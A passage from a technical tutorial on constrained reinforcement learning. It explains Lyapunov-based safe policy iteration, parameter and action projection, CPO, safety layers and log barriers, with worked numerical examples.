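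2. Written out, T_πᵏ[L](s) is the expected discounted cost of the first k steps from s, plus γᵏ times the expected value of L after those steps. As k grows, the second part vanishes and the first becomes the full expected cost of π from s. (In technical terms, T_π is a contraction, and its only fixed point is the cost value function of π.)
3. The expected cost of π from any state s is therefore at most L(s). At the start state, this gives D(π) ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d0.

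The argument does not require π to be close to π_B and works regardless of which states π visits. Chow and colleagues originally proved it without discounting, for problems in which every policy reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of steps. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) restates the results in the discounted form used here.

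### Spending the slack

Using V_D as the Lyapunov function is safe but not very useful, because it permits only policies whose actions in every state are, on average, no more costly than the baseline's. If π_B always plays a = 0.3 in the one-state problem, this choice allows no higher speed, even though the baseline's cost of 0.9 is well below the limit of 2.5.

To use the remaining budget, Chow and colleagues add an auxiliary cost ε(s) ≥ 0 to each state (it has nothing to do with the ε in TRPO and PPO). The Lyapunov function becomes the cost that π_B would incur if it also had to pay this extra amount at every step:

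L(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( d(sₜ, aₜ) + ε(sₜ) ) ], starting from s and following π_B.

Applying T_{π_B} to L includes the current step's real cost but not its auxiliary cost, so T_{π_B}[L](s) = L(s) − ε(s). This is at most L(s), so the first condition for a Lyapunov function always holds. The second condition, L(s₀) ≤ d0, holds as long as the expected discounted sum of the auxiliary costs under π_B is at most the slack, d0 − D(π_B).

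The simplest choice is the same auxiliary cost in every state. Its discounted sum is ε/(1 − γ), so the largest value that fits is

ε = (1 − γ)(d0 − D(π_B)).

This also makes the limit at each state easy to interpret. With a constant ε, L(s) = V_D(s) + ε/(1 − γ), and the inequality T_π[L](s) ≤ L(s) becomes

Σₐ π(a|s) Q_D(s, a) + γε/(1 − γ) ≤ V_D(s) + ε/(1 − γ).

Moving the constants to the right and V_D(s) to the left gives

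Σₐ π(a|s) A_D(s, a) ≤ ε.

In other words, the new policy's expected cost advantage over the baseline must be at most ε in every state.

The identity behind TRPO provides a second way to check that this is safe. Applied to cost, it says that

D(π) − D(π_B) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_D(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the average is over trajectories of the new policy π. If the expected advantage is at most ε in every state, the right-hand side is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is exactly the slack. Hence D(π) ≤ d0. (Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, prove an equivalent identity in which each advantage is multiplied by 1 − π_B(a|s)/π(a|s). The additional term makes no difference, because the baseline's own advantages average to zero.)

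A bound that holds in every state also holds for any average over states, so this argument, unlike TRPO, does not need to approximate the states that the new policy will visit.

In the one-state problem, starting from a = 0.3, the slack is 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6 and the auxiliary cost is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16. The cost advantage of playing a is a² − 0.09, so the limit is

a² − 0.09 ≤ 0.16, or a ≤ 0.5.

This equals the true limit. Reward increases with speed, so the next policy uses 0.5, which is optimal, and no policy along the way violates the constraint. At the following update the slack is zero, so the policy does not change.

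The method also solves the two-action problem from the previous section, where both pure policies are wrong and no fixed Lagrange multiplier could single out the right mixture. It can produce a random policy because it limits action probabilities. If the baseline never takes the costly action, the slack is the full limit of 5 and the auxiliary cost is 0.5. A policy that takes the costly action with probability x has an expected cost advantage of x, so the best permitted policy has x = 0.5.

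### When the permitted policies leave out the best one

Both examples have only one state, so the slack does not need to be divided between states. With more states, the division matters, and the limits can rule out the best policy.

Suppose the agent starts in room A or room B with equal probability and stays there forever. In both rooms, it chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost equal to its square. The reward is equal to the speed in room A and twice the speed in room B. With γ = 0.9, speeds of a and b give

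J = 5a + 10b and D = 5a² + 5b².

For d0 = 2.5, the best speeds are about 0.32 in room A and 0.63 in room B, with J = 7.91. The baseline uses a speed of 0.3 in both rooms, so its cost is 0.9 and the slack is again 1.6. Because the agent spends half its time in each room on average, the two auxiliary costs can total at most 0.32. The table compares four ways to divide them.

| Auxiliary cost in A and B | Fastest permitted speeds | Reward J |
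|---|---|---|
| 0.32 and 0 | 0.64 and 0.30 | 6.20 |
| 0.16 and 0.16 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 7.50 |
| 0 and 0.32 | 0.30 and 0.64 | 7.90 |
| 0.01 and 0.31 | 0.32 and 0.63 | 7.91 |

All four policies have a cost of exactly 2.5, so they are feasible but have no slack, and further updates cannot improve them. With equal auxiliary costs, the agent gets stuck at a speed of 0.5 in both rooms, although slowing down in room A would free up budget that is worth twice as much in room B. The Lagrangian method avoids this because it applies the same multiplier to cost in both rooms. With a multiplier of about 1.58, the best speeds are 0.32 in room A and 0.63 in room B.

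The last row of the table shows that some division of the slack permits the optimal policy, but finding that division required knowing the optimal policy. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this difficulty, and *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (2021), which builds on the same framework, describes it as a general limitation.

Chow and colleagues instead choose the auxiliary costs with a linear program that maximizes their sum over all states. Larger auxiliary costs permit more policies, so the best one is more likely to be among them. But this criterion does not account for reward. All four rows of the table have a sum of 0.32, so they are equally good under the linear program. When π_B visits some states more often than others, the solution puts all the slack into the state that π_B visits least, because slack there uses the least budget. Extra freedom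 may be of little use in that state. A constant auxiliary cost, which Chow and colleagues also derive and use in their learned algorithms, at least gives the agent some slack in every state.

The paper does prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if π_B is already close enough to it. The distance here is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities in a state. In discounted form, the condition requires that this distance be at most

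(1 − γ)² (d0 − D(π_B)) / (2 D_max)

in every state, where D_max is the largest possible cost of one step. (A second requirement can make the bound smaller still.) In the one-state problem, this comes to 0.008, while the distance between always playing 0.3 and always playing 0.5 is 1. The permitted set contained the optimal policy anyway, so the condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It is also hard to check, as the paper notes, because it depends on the distance to a policy that nobody has found yet.

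When the condition holds, ordinary dynamic programming can find the optimal policy within the limits, one state at a time. Chow and colleagues believe this was the first result to connect optimality in CMDPs with Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming.

### Safe policy iteration

The full algorithm, safe policy iteration, repeats the update and uses each new policy as the next baseline. It begins with a feasible policy π₀, and at iteration k it does the following:

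1. Compute the expected cost of πₖ from every state, and use the slack to set the auxiliary cost and the Lyapunov function.
2. Compute the reward Q-function of πₖ.
3. In each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s, a) subject to the Lyapunov limit there. The result is πₖ₊₁.

With a finite number of actions, step 3 is a small linear program for each state. Continuous actions need further approximations, such as linearising the limits.

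Chow and colleagues prove three properties of the algorithm. First, if πₖ is feasible, so is πₖ₊₁, by the proof given earlier. Second, the expected reward never falls in any state from one iteration to the next. Since πₖ always satisfies its own limits, the algorithm can keep it, and replaces it only with a policy that is at least as good for the next step. Applying the reward version of the Bellman operator repeatedly then shows that the new policy is at least as good over the long run. Third, the sequence of policies converges if the optimisation problems include small extra terms that break ties.

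None of this guarantees convergence to the best feasible policy. Improvement in every state is part of what traps the agent in the two-room problem, where the best policy earns less in room A than the policy with equal speeds. To move from the equal-speed policy to the best one, the algorithm would have to accept a loss in room A in exchange for a larger gain in room B.

The proofs also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly, which generally requires a known model of the environment. Errors in a learned critic can undermine the guarantee.

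The algorithm also needs a feasible policy to start from. With a known model this is easy to find, by ignoring reward and computing the policy with the lowest constraint cost. If that policy is infeasible, no feasible policy exists. In an unknown environment, though, the agent may have to act unsafely to learn which policies are safe. Mhamed and Gu argue that a feasible initial policy can be hard to create, so the Lyapunov approach needs another optimiser alongside it, which makes it less general. This objection is fair for an agent that learns from scratch, but weaker when engineers already have a cautious controller they want to improve, such as a robot's existing slow-speed program.

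### Planning on a grid with obstacles

Chow and colleagues tested their methods on a grid of 25 × 25 cells. An agent starts in one corner and must reach a goal on the opposite side. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and reaching the goal adds 1,000. Some cells contain obstacles. The agent can pass through them, but each pass adds 1 to the constraint cost. With probability 0.05, a move takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell. In the standard setting, 30% of the cells are obstacles, the limit d0 is 5 and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. All results are averages over 20 trials.

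The first experiments gave the algorithms a full model of the grid and varied the share of obstacles from 0 to 50%. Every method started from the policy with the lowest constraint cost. The researchers tested safe policy iteration and safe value iteration, a related algorithm that updates the Q-function and the Lyapunov function together and has no guarantee of steady improvement. They compared both with the Lagrangian method, an exact linear program for the whole CMDP and four conservative algorithms. Two of the conservative algorithms used the step-wise surrogate, and the other two used an older approach that fixes a restricted set of feasible policies before considering reward.

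| Method | Feasibility | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe policy iteration | Feasible at every obstacle density | Good at every density |
| Safe value iteration | Always feasible | Near-optimal with few obstacles, worse with many |
| Lagrangian | Violations as obstacles increased | Near-optimal in most settings |
| Four conservative algorithms | Feasible | Little better than the starting policy |

Safe policy iteration and the step-wise surrogate probably differ because Lyapunov limits change with the baseline policy. Suppose the current policy takes 50 steps to reach the goal and hits nothing. Without discounting, the constant auxiliary cost is the slack divided by the expected number of steps, or 5/50 = 0.1. If a shortcut crosses one obstacle, the new policy may take it about 10% of the time, which uses only 0.1 of the budget of 5. The next update starts from this new policy and raises the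 probability to about 20%. After about twelve updates, the agent can take the shortcut every time, whereas under the step-wise limit the probability can never rise above 2.5%.

However, the optimality theorem cannot explain the good rewards. In its undiscounted form, it applies only if the distance between the baseline and the optimal policy is at most the slack divided by 2T²D_max in every state. With T = 200 and a slack of at most 5, that limit is about 0.00006. A cautious starting policy that avoids obstacles will almost never be that close to the optimal one. The results are encouraging evidence about this type of grid, but they don't prove that other problems will behave the same way.

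On a larger grid of 60 × 60 cells, each round of policy optimisation took about 25 seconds. Safe policy iteration needed 60 rounds, or about 25 minutes in total, and safe value iteration needed around 200, or nearly an hour and a half. The exact linear program took over 9,500 seconds (more than two and a half hours), but it returned an optimal policy. The time saved should grow with the size of the problem, because the Lyapunov methods solve many small linear programs instead of a single very large one.

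Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, still consider this computationally demanding because the Lyapunov method requires a linear program at every step of policy evaluation. They also object that the heuristics that avoid the linear program sacrifice the theoretical guarantees. Their objection is too strong for the constant auxiliary cost, which has a simple formula. The feasibility proof fully applies to it when evaluation is exact.

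Satija and colleagues' own method also sets a limit at every state. The expected cost so far (the backward value function) plus the expected cost still to come must not exceed d0. An agent can learn both quantities from ordinary experience. However, their proof that each new policy is feasible requires very small updates. For episodes of T steps, the total variation distance between successive policies can be at most the slack divided by 2T²D_max, the same number as in the optimality condition above. The Lyapunov proof allows an update of any size as long as it respects the limits. Either method may produce a suboptimal final policy, and Satija and colleagues leave the size of the gap as an open question.

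### Learning without a model

In most applications, the agent has to learn about the environment from experience. Chow and colleagues developed two algorithms for this case, safe DQN (SDQN) and safe DPI (SDPI). SDQN extends deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns the value of always taking the best available action. SDPI is closer to safe policy iteration and learns the value of the current policy. Both store past experience in a replay buffer and train three networks, which estimate the future reward, the future constraint cost and the number of steps remaining.

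The last two networks supply everything needed to compute the limits. The algorithm divides the estimated slack by the estimated number of steps from the start to get the auxiliary cost. It then finds the best permitted action probabilities for a batch of recorded states and trains a separate policy network to reproduce them. This technique, called policy distillation, avoids solving a linear program for every state in a large problem. *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning* (2021) later built on SDQN and kept the distillation step.

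Even the small linear programs can be avoided. If the objective includes a small bonus for randomness, with weight τ, the best permitted policy has the form

π(a|s) ∝ exp( (Q(s, a) − λ(s) Q_L(s, a)) / τ ),

where Q_L is the Q-function that corresponds to the Lyapunov function. The number λ(s) is a Lagrange multiplier, so the method does put a price on cost after all. But there is a separate price for each state, and the algorithm finds it with a quick one-dimensional search before it updates the policy, instead of adjusting it after violations.

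The learning experiments used the same grid, with limits of 1 and 5. The agent observed its position directly in one version and an image of the whole map in the other. The researchers compared SDQN and SDPI with unconstrained versions of the same algorithms and with Lagrangian versions whose multiplier they had tuned by an extensive search.

SDQN and SDPI achieved good rewards, in some cases similar to those of the unconstrained algorithms. Once they had found a safe policy, all later policies remained safe. The Lagrangian versions often earned less, violated the constraint more often during training and depended heavily on their initial conditions. With a limit of 5 and direct observation of the position, they did not stay safe throughout. Learning the multiplier by gradient steps gave similar or worse results. (These comparisons predate PID control of the multiplier.)

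The experiments did not fully test the guarantee. To make the tasks harder, the researchers started training from a random policy, which probably hits far more than five obstacles per episode on a grid with this many. The early policies were therefore likely infeasible, and the proof does not cover infeasible policies. The results do support the claim that the learned limits can steer an agent towards a feasible policy and then keep it there, at least on a small grid with four possible moves.

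## Projecting parameters or actions: Lyapunov constraints in policy-gradient training

SDQN and SDPI assume a small number of possible actions. A robot that sets its own speed or joint torques has infinitely many, so the Lyapunov constraint at each state contains an integral over all of them. If the robot's state is also continuous, there are infinitely many constraints. Chow and colleagues (2019, revised 2020) addressed both difficulties by building the Lyapunov constraints into policy-gradient training in two ways. Parameter projection (θ-projection) corrects each update to the network's weights, while action projection (a-projection) corrects each action just before the agent takes it.

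In one application, Chow and colleagues trained a robot to navigate a building. Data for such a task is limited, so partly trained policies run on the real robot to collect more. The researchers therefore want every intermediate policy to be safe enough to deploy. Their robot weighed 150 kilograms, so a policy that was unsafe for only part of training could do real damage.

### Projecting the parameters

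Parameter projection starts from the update in safe policy iteration, but considers only policies that the network can represent. It maximises J(θ) subject to

Σₐ (π_θ(a|s) − π_B(a|s)) Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε(s) at every state s,

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. With a constant auxiliary cost ε, the functions Q_L and Q_D differ only by a constant. The condition is then the same as in the previous section, where the new policy's expected cost advantage over the baseline could be at most ε in every state.

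Chow and colleagues simplify this problem in three steps:

1. They replace the objective and the left-hand side of each limit with linear approximations around the baseline parameters θ_B. If Δ = θ − θ_B is the change in the parameters, the objective becomes ∇J·Δ.
2. They subtract a penalty (β/2) ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence between the new policy and the baseline. This keeps the update small, so that the linear approximations stay reasonably accurate. In theory, a large enough β guarantees improvement, but in practice the designer tunes it.
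3. They average the limits over a sample of states. Checking only the state with the largest violation would be equivalent to checking every state, but a maximum is not a smooth function, which can make gradient methods unstable. TRPO makes a similar change when it limits the average KL divergence instead of the largest.

Averaging weakens the guarantee, because the baseline policy determines which states are in the sample. Suppose a robot enters a narrow corridor on 10% of its trips and always drives slowly there, at no cost. Driving fast in the corridor has a cost of 10, the limit on expected cost is 1, and there is no discounting. Driving fast seems to meet the limit, since a cost of 10 on 10% of trips gives an expected cost of 1. Entering the corridor on every trip seems to add no cost, since the baseline drives slowly there. A policy that makes both changes has an expected cost of 10.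 Separate limits at each state would prevent this, because they restrict the robot's speed in the corridor however often it goes there. The KL penalty makes such a large change unlikely in a single update, but smaller errors of the same kind remain.

Averaging also helps in the two-room problem from the previous section, where equal limits trapped the agent. An averaged limit lets the agent slow down in room A and use the saved budget in room B.

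### Constrained policy optimization

With a constant auxiliary cost, the averaged limit becomes very simple. Its right-hand side is (1 − γ)(d0 − D(π_B)). By the policy gradient theorem, its left-hand side is (1 − γ) ∇D·Δ, provided that the sample contains states in proportion to their discounted visits. Dividing by 1 − γ gives

D(π_B) + ∇D·Δ ≤ d0.

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this constraint. CPO therefore enforces a Lyapunov limit, averaged over states and linearised, although its inventors derived it from TRPO without using Lyapunov functions. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly describes Lyapunov methods as another form of trust-region or projection method.

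CPO limits the KL divergence to a fixed δ instead of penalising it. Before any linearisation, its update maximises the expected reward advantage over the states that the current policy πₖ visits, subject to

D(πₖ) + E[ A_D(s, a) ]/(1 − γ) ≤ d0 and average KL divergence ≤ δ,

where the new policy chooses the actions a. For a neural network, even this is too expensive to solve directly, so CPO linearises the objective and the cost. The solution then has the form

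Δ = (1/κ) H⁻¹(∇J − λ∇D),

where κ and λ are the Lagrange multipliers for the KL limit and the cost limit. Here λ is again a price on cost, but CPO computes it from scratch at every update instead of adjusting an old value.

Two further steps deal with errors. After computing Δ, CPO runs a backtracking line search, which tries the full step, checks the two limits above on the sampled data, and shortens the step until both hold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the method in this form. If the policy is already so far over the cost limit that no step within the KL limit can bring the linearised cost back within that limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves in the direction −H⁻¹∇D as far as the KL limit allows.

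Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly an update can violate the constraint. The error they bound is the one in the corridor example: the new policy visits different states from the old one. Let A_max be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. The proof has three steps:

1. If the average total variation distance between the two policies is τ, the shares of discounted time that they spend in each state differ by at most 2γτ/(1 − γ) in total.
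2. Using the old policy's states in place of the new one's therefore changes the estimated cost by at most 2γτA_max/(1 − γ)².
3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, implies that τ is at most √(δ/2).

Together, these give

D(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d0 + √(2δ) γ A_max/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted violation is about 1,400 × A_max. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 100, so the bound is informative only when A_max is below about 0.07. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which makes the factor about 5,600, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. The bound also assumes that the algorithm solves the update exactly, without linearisation or sampling error. It is useful for understanding how the error depends on the step size and the discount factor, but it is far too loose to certify that a robot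 is safe.

In principle, the same analysis supports a stronger guarantee. If the update adds a margin to the estimated cost, proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, every policy it produces is feasible. But the margin grows so quickly as γ approaches 1 that Achiam and colleagues expected the steps to be too small in practice. They instead gave CPO a more modest safety margin by training a model to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state and adding this probability to the constraint cost.

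A later method, C-TRPO, changes the trust region itself. According to *CSPO* (2026), it replaces the KL divergence with a distance measure that also depends on the constraint, and a parameter sets how much weight the constraint gets. Updates become more conservative near the constraint limit. If the policy is already unsafe, C-TRPO switches to a recovery step that minimises cost within an ordinary KL limit.

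### The safety layer

Action projection builds on an idea from Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. They were interested in physical systems such as data-centre cooling, where the temperature should never exceed a threshold. CPO was unsuitable because it controls only expected cost, and they wanted the constraint to hold in every state the system visits.

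Their method assumes that a sensor reports the constrained quantity c(s), such as a temperature, and that its value after the next step is approximately linear in the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

A small neural network learns the vector g(s), which describes how sensitive the quantity is to each component of the action. The policy network proposes an action â, and an additional last layer, the safety layer, finds the closest action that keeps the predicted value within a limit C:

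minimise ½‖a − â‖² over a, subject to c(s) + g(s)ᵀa ≤ C.

This is a quadratic program, since the objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear. To solve it, one introduces a multiplier λ for the constraint and sets the derivative with respect to a to zero, which gives a − â + λg = 0, or a = â − λg. If the proposed action already meets the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise the corrected action lies exactly on the limit, and substituting it into c + gᵀa = C determines λ. The full solution is

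a = â − λg(s), with λ = max(0, (g(s)ᵀâ + c(s) − C)/(g(s)ᵀg(s))).

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, must not go past 0.9, and moves by 0.1 in one step for each unit of velocity. The network proposes a velocity of 1, which would take the ball to 0.95. The formula gives λ = (0.1 + 0.85 − 0.9)/0.01 = 5, so the corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9.

Dalal and colleagues trained g on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and then added the layer to DDPG. In four simulated tasks with a ball or a spaceship, none of the ten runs per task violated a constraint in the evaluation episodes. DDPG with a penalty near the boundary violated the constraint in a significant share of episodes, whatever the width of the penalised zone. The layer started correcting the agent some distance before the real boundary to allow for inertia. These tasks suit the method because an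 agent close to a wall can avoid it by changing its next few actions. The method would be of little use where a harmless-looking action makes an accident unavoidable a hundred steps later.

### A Lyapunov limit inside the network

A long-run cost limit seems a poor fit for a layer that looks only one step ahead. The Lyapunov approach makes the combination possible, because it has already converted the long-run limit into one for each state. For a deterministic policy, the limit at state s is

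Q_L(s, a) − Q_L(s, π_B(s)) ≤ ε(s).

Chow and colleagues linearise the left-hand side around the baseline's action. With g(s) now standing for the gradient of Q_L with respect to the action, at a = π_B(s), the layer solves

minimise ½‖a − â‖² over a, subject to g(s)ᵀ(a − π_B(s)) ≤ ε(s).

For a single constraint, the solution is again a simple formula:

a = â − λ(s)g(s), with λ(s) = max(0, (g(s)ᵀ(â − π_B(s)) − ε(s))/(g(s)ᵀg(s))).

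The formula in the 2019 version by Chow and colleagues has a sign error. It adds λ(s)g(s) to the proposed action, which would push the action further past the limit. The 2020 version correctly subtracts this term.

The layer turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. The policy is now the whole network, including the layer, and its parameters are still θ. For any θ, the layer keeps the agent's actions within the linearised limits, so a standard policy-gradient method can maximise J over θ without a separate constraint. The gradient passes through the layer during backpropagation.

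But part of the gradient is lost on the way. While a correction is active, the derivative of the layer's output with respect to â is

I − g gᵀ/(gᵀg),

where I is the identity matrix, and this removes the component of the gradient along g. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls the underlying problem "action aliasing": many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward. If the action consists of speed and steering, and cost depends only on speed, the network can still learn to steer while the layer is limiting its speed. But it gets no signal to propose a lower speed. One can also treat the layer as part of the environment, which avoids differentiating through it, but all the unsafe proposals that lead to the same action still earn the same reward.

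How much this matters depends on how often the layer intervenes. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, report that a related Lyapunov projection in their earlier work was active up to about 70% of the time on robot arms with many joints.

Action projection also has a weakness of state-wise limits that parameter projection avoids. Chow and colleagues suggest that action projection is the less conservative of the two, which fits many of their experiments. But it is more conservative in the two-room problem, because a safety layer with equal auxiliary costs keeps the agent at the same speed in both rooms.

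### Why a linear limit can overshoot

Both projections can be worked out by hand in the one-state problem. As before, the baseline chooses a = 0.3, at a cost of 0.9, and the limit is 2.5. Suppose an unconstrained update would choose a = 0.9.

For parameter projection, let the action itself be the only parameter. The gradient of D = 10a² at 0.3 is 6, so the constraint is

0.9 + 6(a − 0.3) ≤ 2.5, or a ≤ 0.567.

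For action projection, the auxiliary cost is 0.16 and the gradient of Q_L is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The formula gives λ = (0.6 × 0.6 − 0.16)/0.36 = 0.556, and the corrected action is 0.9 − 0.556 × 0.6 = 0.567. (With the wrong sign, it would be 1.233, which is outside the permitted range of speeds.)

Both methods therefore choose 0.567, which has a cost of 3.21 and exceeds the limit by 28%. The exact Lyapunov limit in the previous section allowed only 0.5. Since this problem has a single state and the calculation uses no learned estimates, the entire error comes from replacing the cost curve with its tangent at 0.3. The curve bends upwards, so the tangent underestimates the cost of every other speed.

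The next update starts from an infeasible baseline, so the slack is negative and the constraint forces the agent to slow down. The middle column of the table shows the updates after that, assuming the reward keeps favoring higher speeds. The last column shows what happens if the algorithm aims for a tighter limit of 2.1.

| Policy | Limit 2.5: action and cost | Limit 2.1: action and cost |
|---|---|---|
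| Baseline | 0.300, 0.90 | 0.300, 0.90 |
| After 1 update | 0.567, 3.21 | 0.500, 2.50 |
| After 2 updates | 0.504, 2.54 | 0.460, 2.12 |
| After 3 updates | 0.500, 2.50 | 0.458, 2.10 |

The updates in the middle column match those of Newton's method for computing the square root of 0.25, which approaches the answer from above. Every policy after the baseline therefore violates the constraint, although the excess is less than 0.001 by the third update.

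The overshoot is worse when the baseline is more cautious. At a speed of 0.1, the cost curve is almost flat, and the linearised limit permits any speed up to 1.3. The safety layer would pass the proposed action of 0.9 unchanged, at a cost of 8.1. At a speed of 0, the gradient is zero, so the linearised constraint permits any speed. This is awkward for methods that must start from a safe policy, because the safest one available may barely move.

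There are several ways to reduce the error:

- **Checking the step.** CPO's line search would detect the overshoot, because in this problem its cost estimate is exact before linearisation. If it halves the step after each failed check, it settles on a speed of 0.433, with a cost of 1.88.
- **Taking smaller steps.** A Gaussian policy chooses actions from a bell curve around a mean. With a standard deviation of 0.1 and a KL limit of 0.01, such a policy can change its mean by at most 0.014 per update, and the linearisation error is then at most 0.002.
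- **Tightening the limit.** Chow and colleagues suggest replacing d0 with (1 − δ)d0, where δ is now a safety factor. In the table, a factor of 16% keeps every policy feasible, but the final reward falls from 5 to 4.58. From a baseline of 0.1, the same factor would still allow the proposed speed of 0.9.
- **Staying near the baseline.** In the 2020 version, the safety layer can first replace the proposed action with the blend (1 − η)â + ηπ_B(s). From a baseline of 0.1, η = 0.5 turns a proposal of 0.9 into exactly 0.5. From a baseline of 0.3, the blend is 0.6, and the layer again returns 0.567.

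Choosing a good δ or η requires some idea of how strongly the cost curve bends, which the designer may not have in a new environment. Small steps and a line search seem more dependable because they adapt to the problem, although a line search still relies on sampled estimates. If a policy still becomes infeasible, Chow and colleagues use a recovery step similar to CPO's, performing gradient descent on D with a separate learning rate. A high rate restores feasibility quickly but can make the policy overly conservative.

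### Fitting the projections to DDPG and PPO

Both projections work with DDPG and PPO, which gives four algorithms. SDDPG and SPPO project the parameters, while SDDPG-a and SPPO-a project the actions. For parameter projection with a KL penalty, the price on cost has a closed form:

λ = max(0, (∇DᵀH⁻¹∇J − β(d0 − D(π_B)))/(∇DᵀH⁻¹∇D)).

SDDPG computes the multiplier λ at each iteration, then moves the actor in the direction that increases Q − λQ_D. In the one-state example, with H = 1 and β chosen so that the unconstrained step reaches 0.9, λ is 0.93. This is close to the optimal value of 1, even though the algorithm has not yet observed a violation.

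CPO is closely tied to TRPO, so it combines easily only with on-policy methods such as PPO. The DDPG versions can also use old data from the replay buffer, though they still collect fresh trajectories with the baseline policy at every iteration. Old data makes the constraint harder to enforce because it comes from policies that behaved differently. Chow and colleagues also point out that CPO's line search prevents end-to-end training by backpropagation, whereas a network with a safety layer can be trained this way.

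SPPO is essentially CPO built on PPO, without the line search. Chow and colleagues use it to represent CPO in their experiments, partly to make the comparison fairer to methods that train end to end. But CPO's line search would have prevented the violation in the one-state example, so comparing with SPPO may understate how well the original CPO enforces a limit.

Action projection is harder with a stochastic policy because the projection formula assumes a single proposed action. In the 2019 version, Chow and colleagues propose projecting both the mean and the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy. In the 2020 version, they leave a learned variance to future work and state that they kept the variance fixed in the experiments, although the appendix describes networks that also output the variance.

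Projecting only the mean action is not enough when the cost is curved. The average of a linear function depends only on the mean, so the linearised limit is the same for a very noisy policy and a nearly deterministic one with the same mean. In the one-state problem, a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.1 to the true cost, and one of 0.2 adds 0.4, so a mean of exactly 0.5 would violate the limit in either case.

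With several constraints, the closed formula for the safety layer holds only if at most one is active at a time. Dalal and colleagues consider this reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since usually only the nearest obstacle matters. In a corner, where two walls are equally close, a designer can treat the distance to the nearer wall as a single constraint. Otherwise, the layer can try each combination of constraints that might be active, which is practical only if few can be active together. It can also run a general quadratic-program solver inside the network, but this is much slower than the formula because the solver takes many small steps for every action. CPO handles multiple constraints more easily because it solves a small optimisation problem with one variable for each constraint and one for the KL limit.

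### Old policies inside new ones

Action projection also becomes more complicated when the algorithm updates the baseline. The safety layer needs π_B(s) to calculate its correction. After the first update, the safe policy consists of the new network and a safety layer that uses the original baseline. If this policy becomes the next baseline, the next safety layer has to evaluate it, and therefore the original baseline too. After 100 updates, choosing a single action could require evaluating 100 earlier policies, along with the critics that supplied their gradients.

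Dropping the old layers would break the chain but also remove their corrections. In the one-state example, the network still outputs 0.9, and the layer reduces this to 0.567. Using the network without the layer as the next baseline would mean starting from a policy with a cost of 8.1. The pseudocode in the 2020 paper by Chow and colleagues labels the baseline π_θₖ and does not specify how to store the earlier corrections.

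Policy distillation, which Chow and colleagues had already used in SDQN and SDPI, trains a new network to reproduce the corrected actions, so that it can serve as the next baseline without any of its predecessors. The copy is only approximate, however, and a small error can matter when the policy is at the limit. If the corrected action is 0.5 and the new network learns 0.52, its cost is 2.70, and the next update again starts from an infeasible baseline.

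## The barrier view: an objective that resists approaching the limit

Projection methods correct an update or an action only when it would break the limit, so their policies tend to end up exactly on the limit, where any error in the wrong direction causes a violation. If a critic's errors are as likely to be too low as too high, roughly half the policies that aim for the limit will exceed it. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) reports that CPO oscillates around the limit with high overshoot. It attributes this to noisy cost estimates and to the constraint having no effect on the update until the policy is close to the limit.

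A barrier adds a term to the objective that falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit, so the agent starts holding back before it reaches the limit and settles some distance inside the feasible set. This margin keeps small errors from pushing the cost over the limit, but it reduces the reward somewhat.

Kushwaha and Biron explain that in control engineering, a barrier function defines a set of safe states, and the system is safe if it never leaves that set. The barriers in this section instead apply to expected cost, so single runs can still exceed the limit.

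### The log barrier

The standard choice is a logarithm of the slack. The agent maximises

B(θ) = J(θ) + μ log(d0 − D(θ)),

where the weight μ > 0 sets the strength of the barrier. The gradient is

∇B = ∇J − (μ/(d0 − D)) ∇D.

This has the same form as the gradient of the Lagrangian, with μ/(d0 − D) as the weight on cost. But the weight depends only on the current slack, d0 − D, so there is no multiplier to learn. It is small when the policy is far from the limit and grows without bound as the slack approaches zero.

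In the one-state problem, setting the gradient to zero gives a = (√(μ² + 25) − μ)/10. The table shows where the agent settles at several values of the weight μ.

| Barrier weight μ | Action a | Reward J | Cost D (limit 2.5) | Price at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 4.10 | 1.68 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.452 | 4.52 | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.490 | 4.90 | 2.40 | 1.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.499 | 4.99 | 2.49 | 1.00 |

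A smaller weight brings the agent closer to the best feasible reward of 5, but it also makes the barrier rise more abruptly near the limit. With μ = 0.1 and a = 0.3, the penalty is only 0.06, so the barrier has little effect on the agent until it has almost reached the limit.

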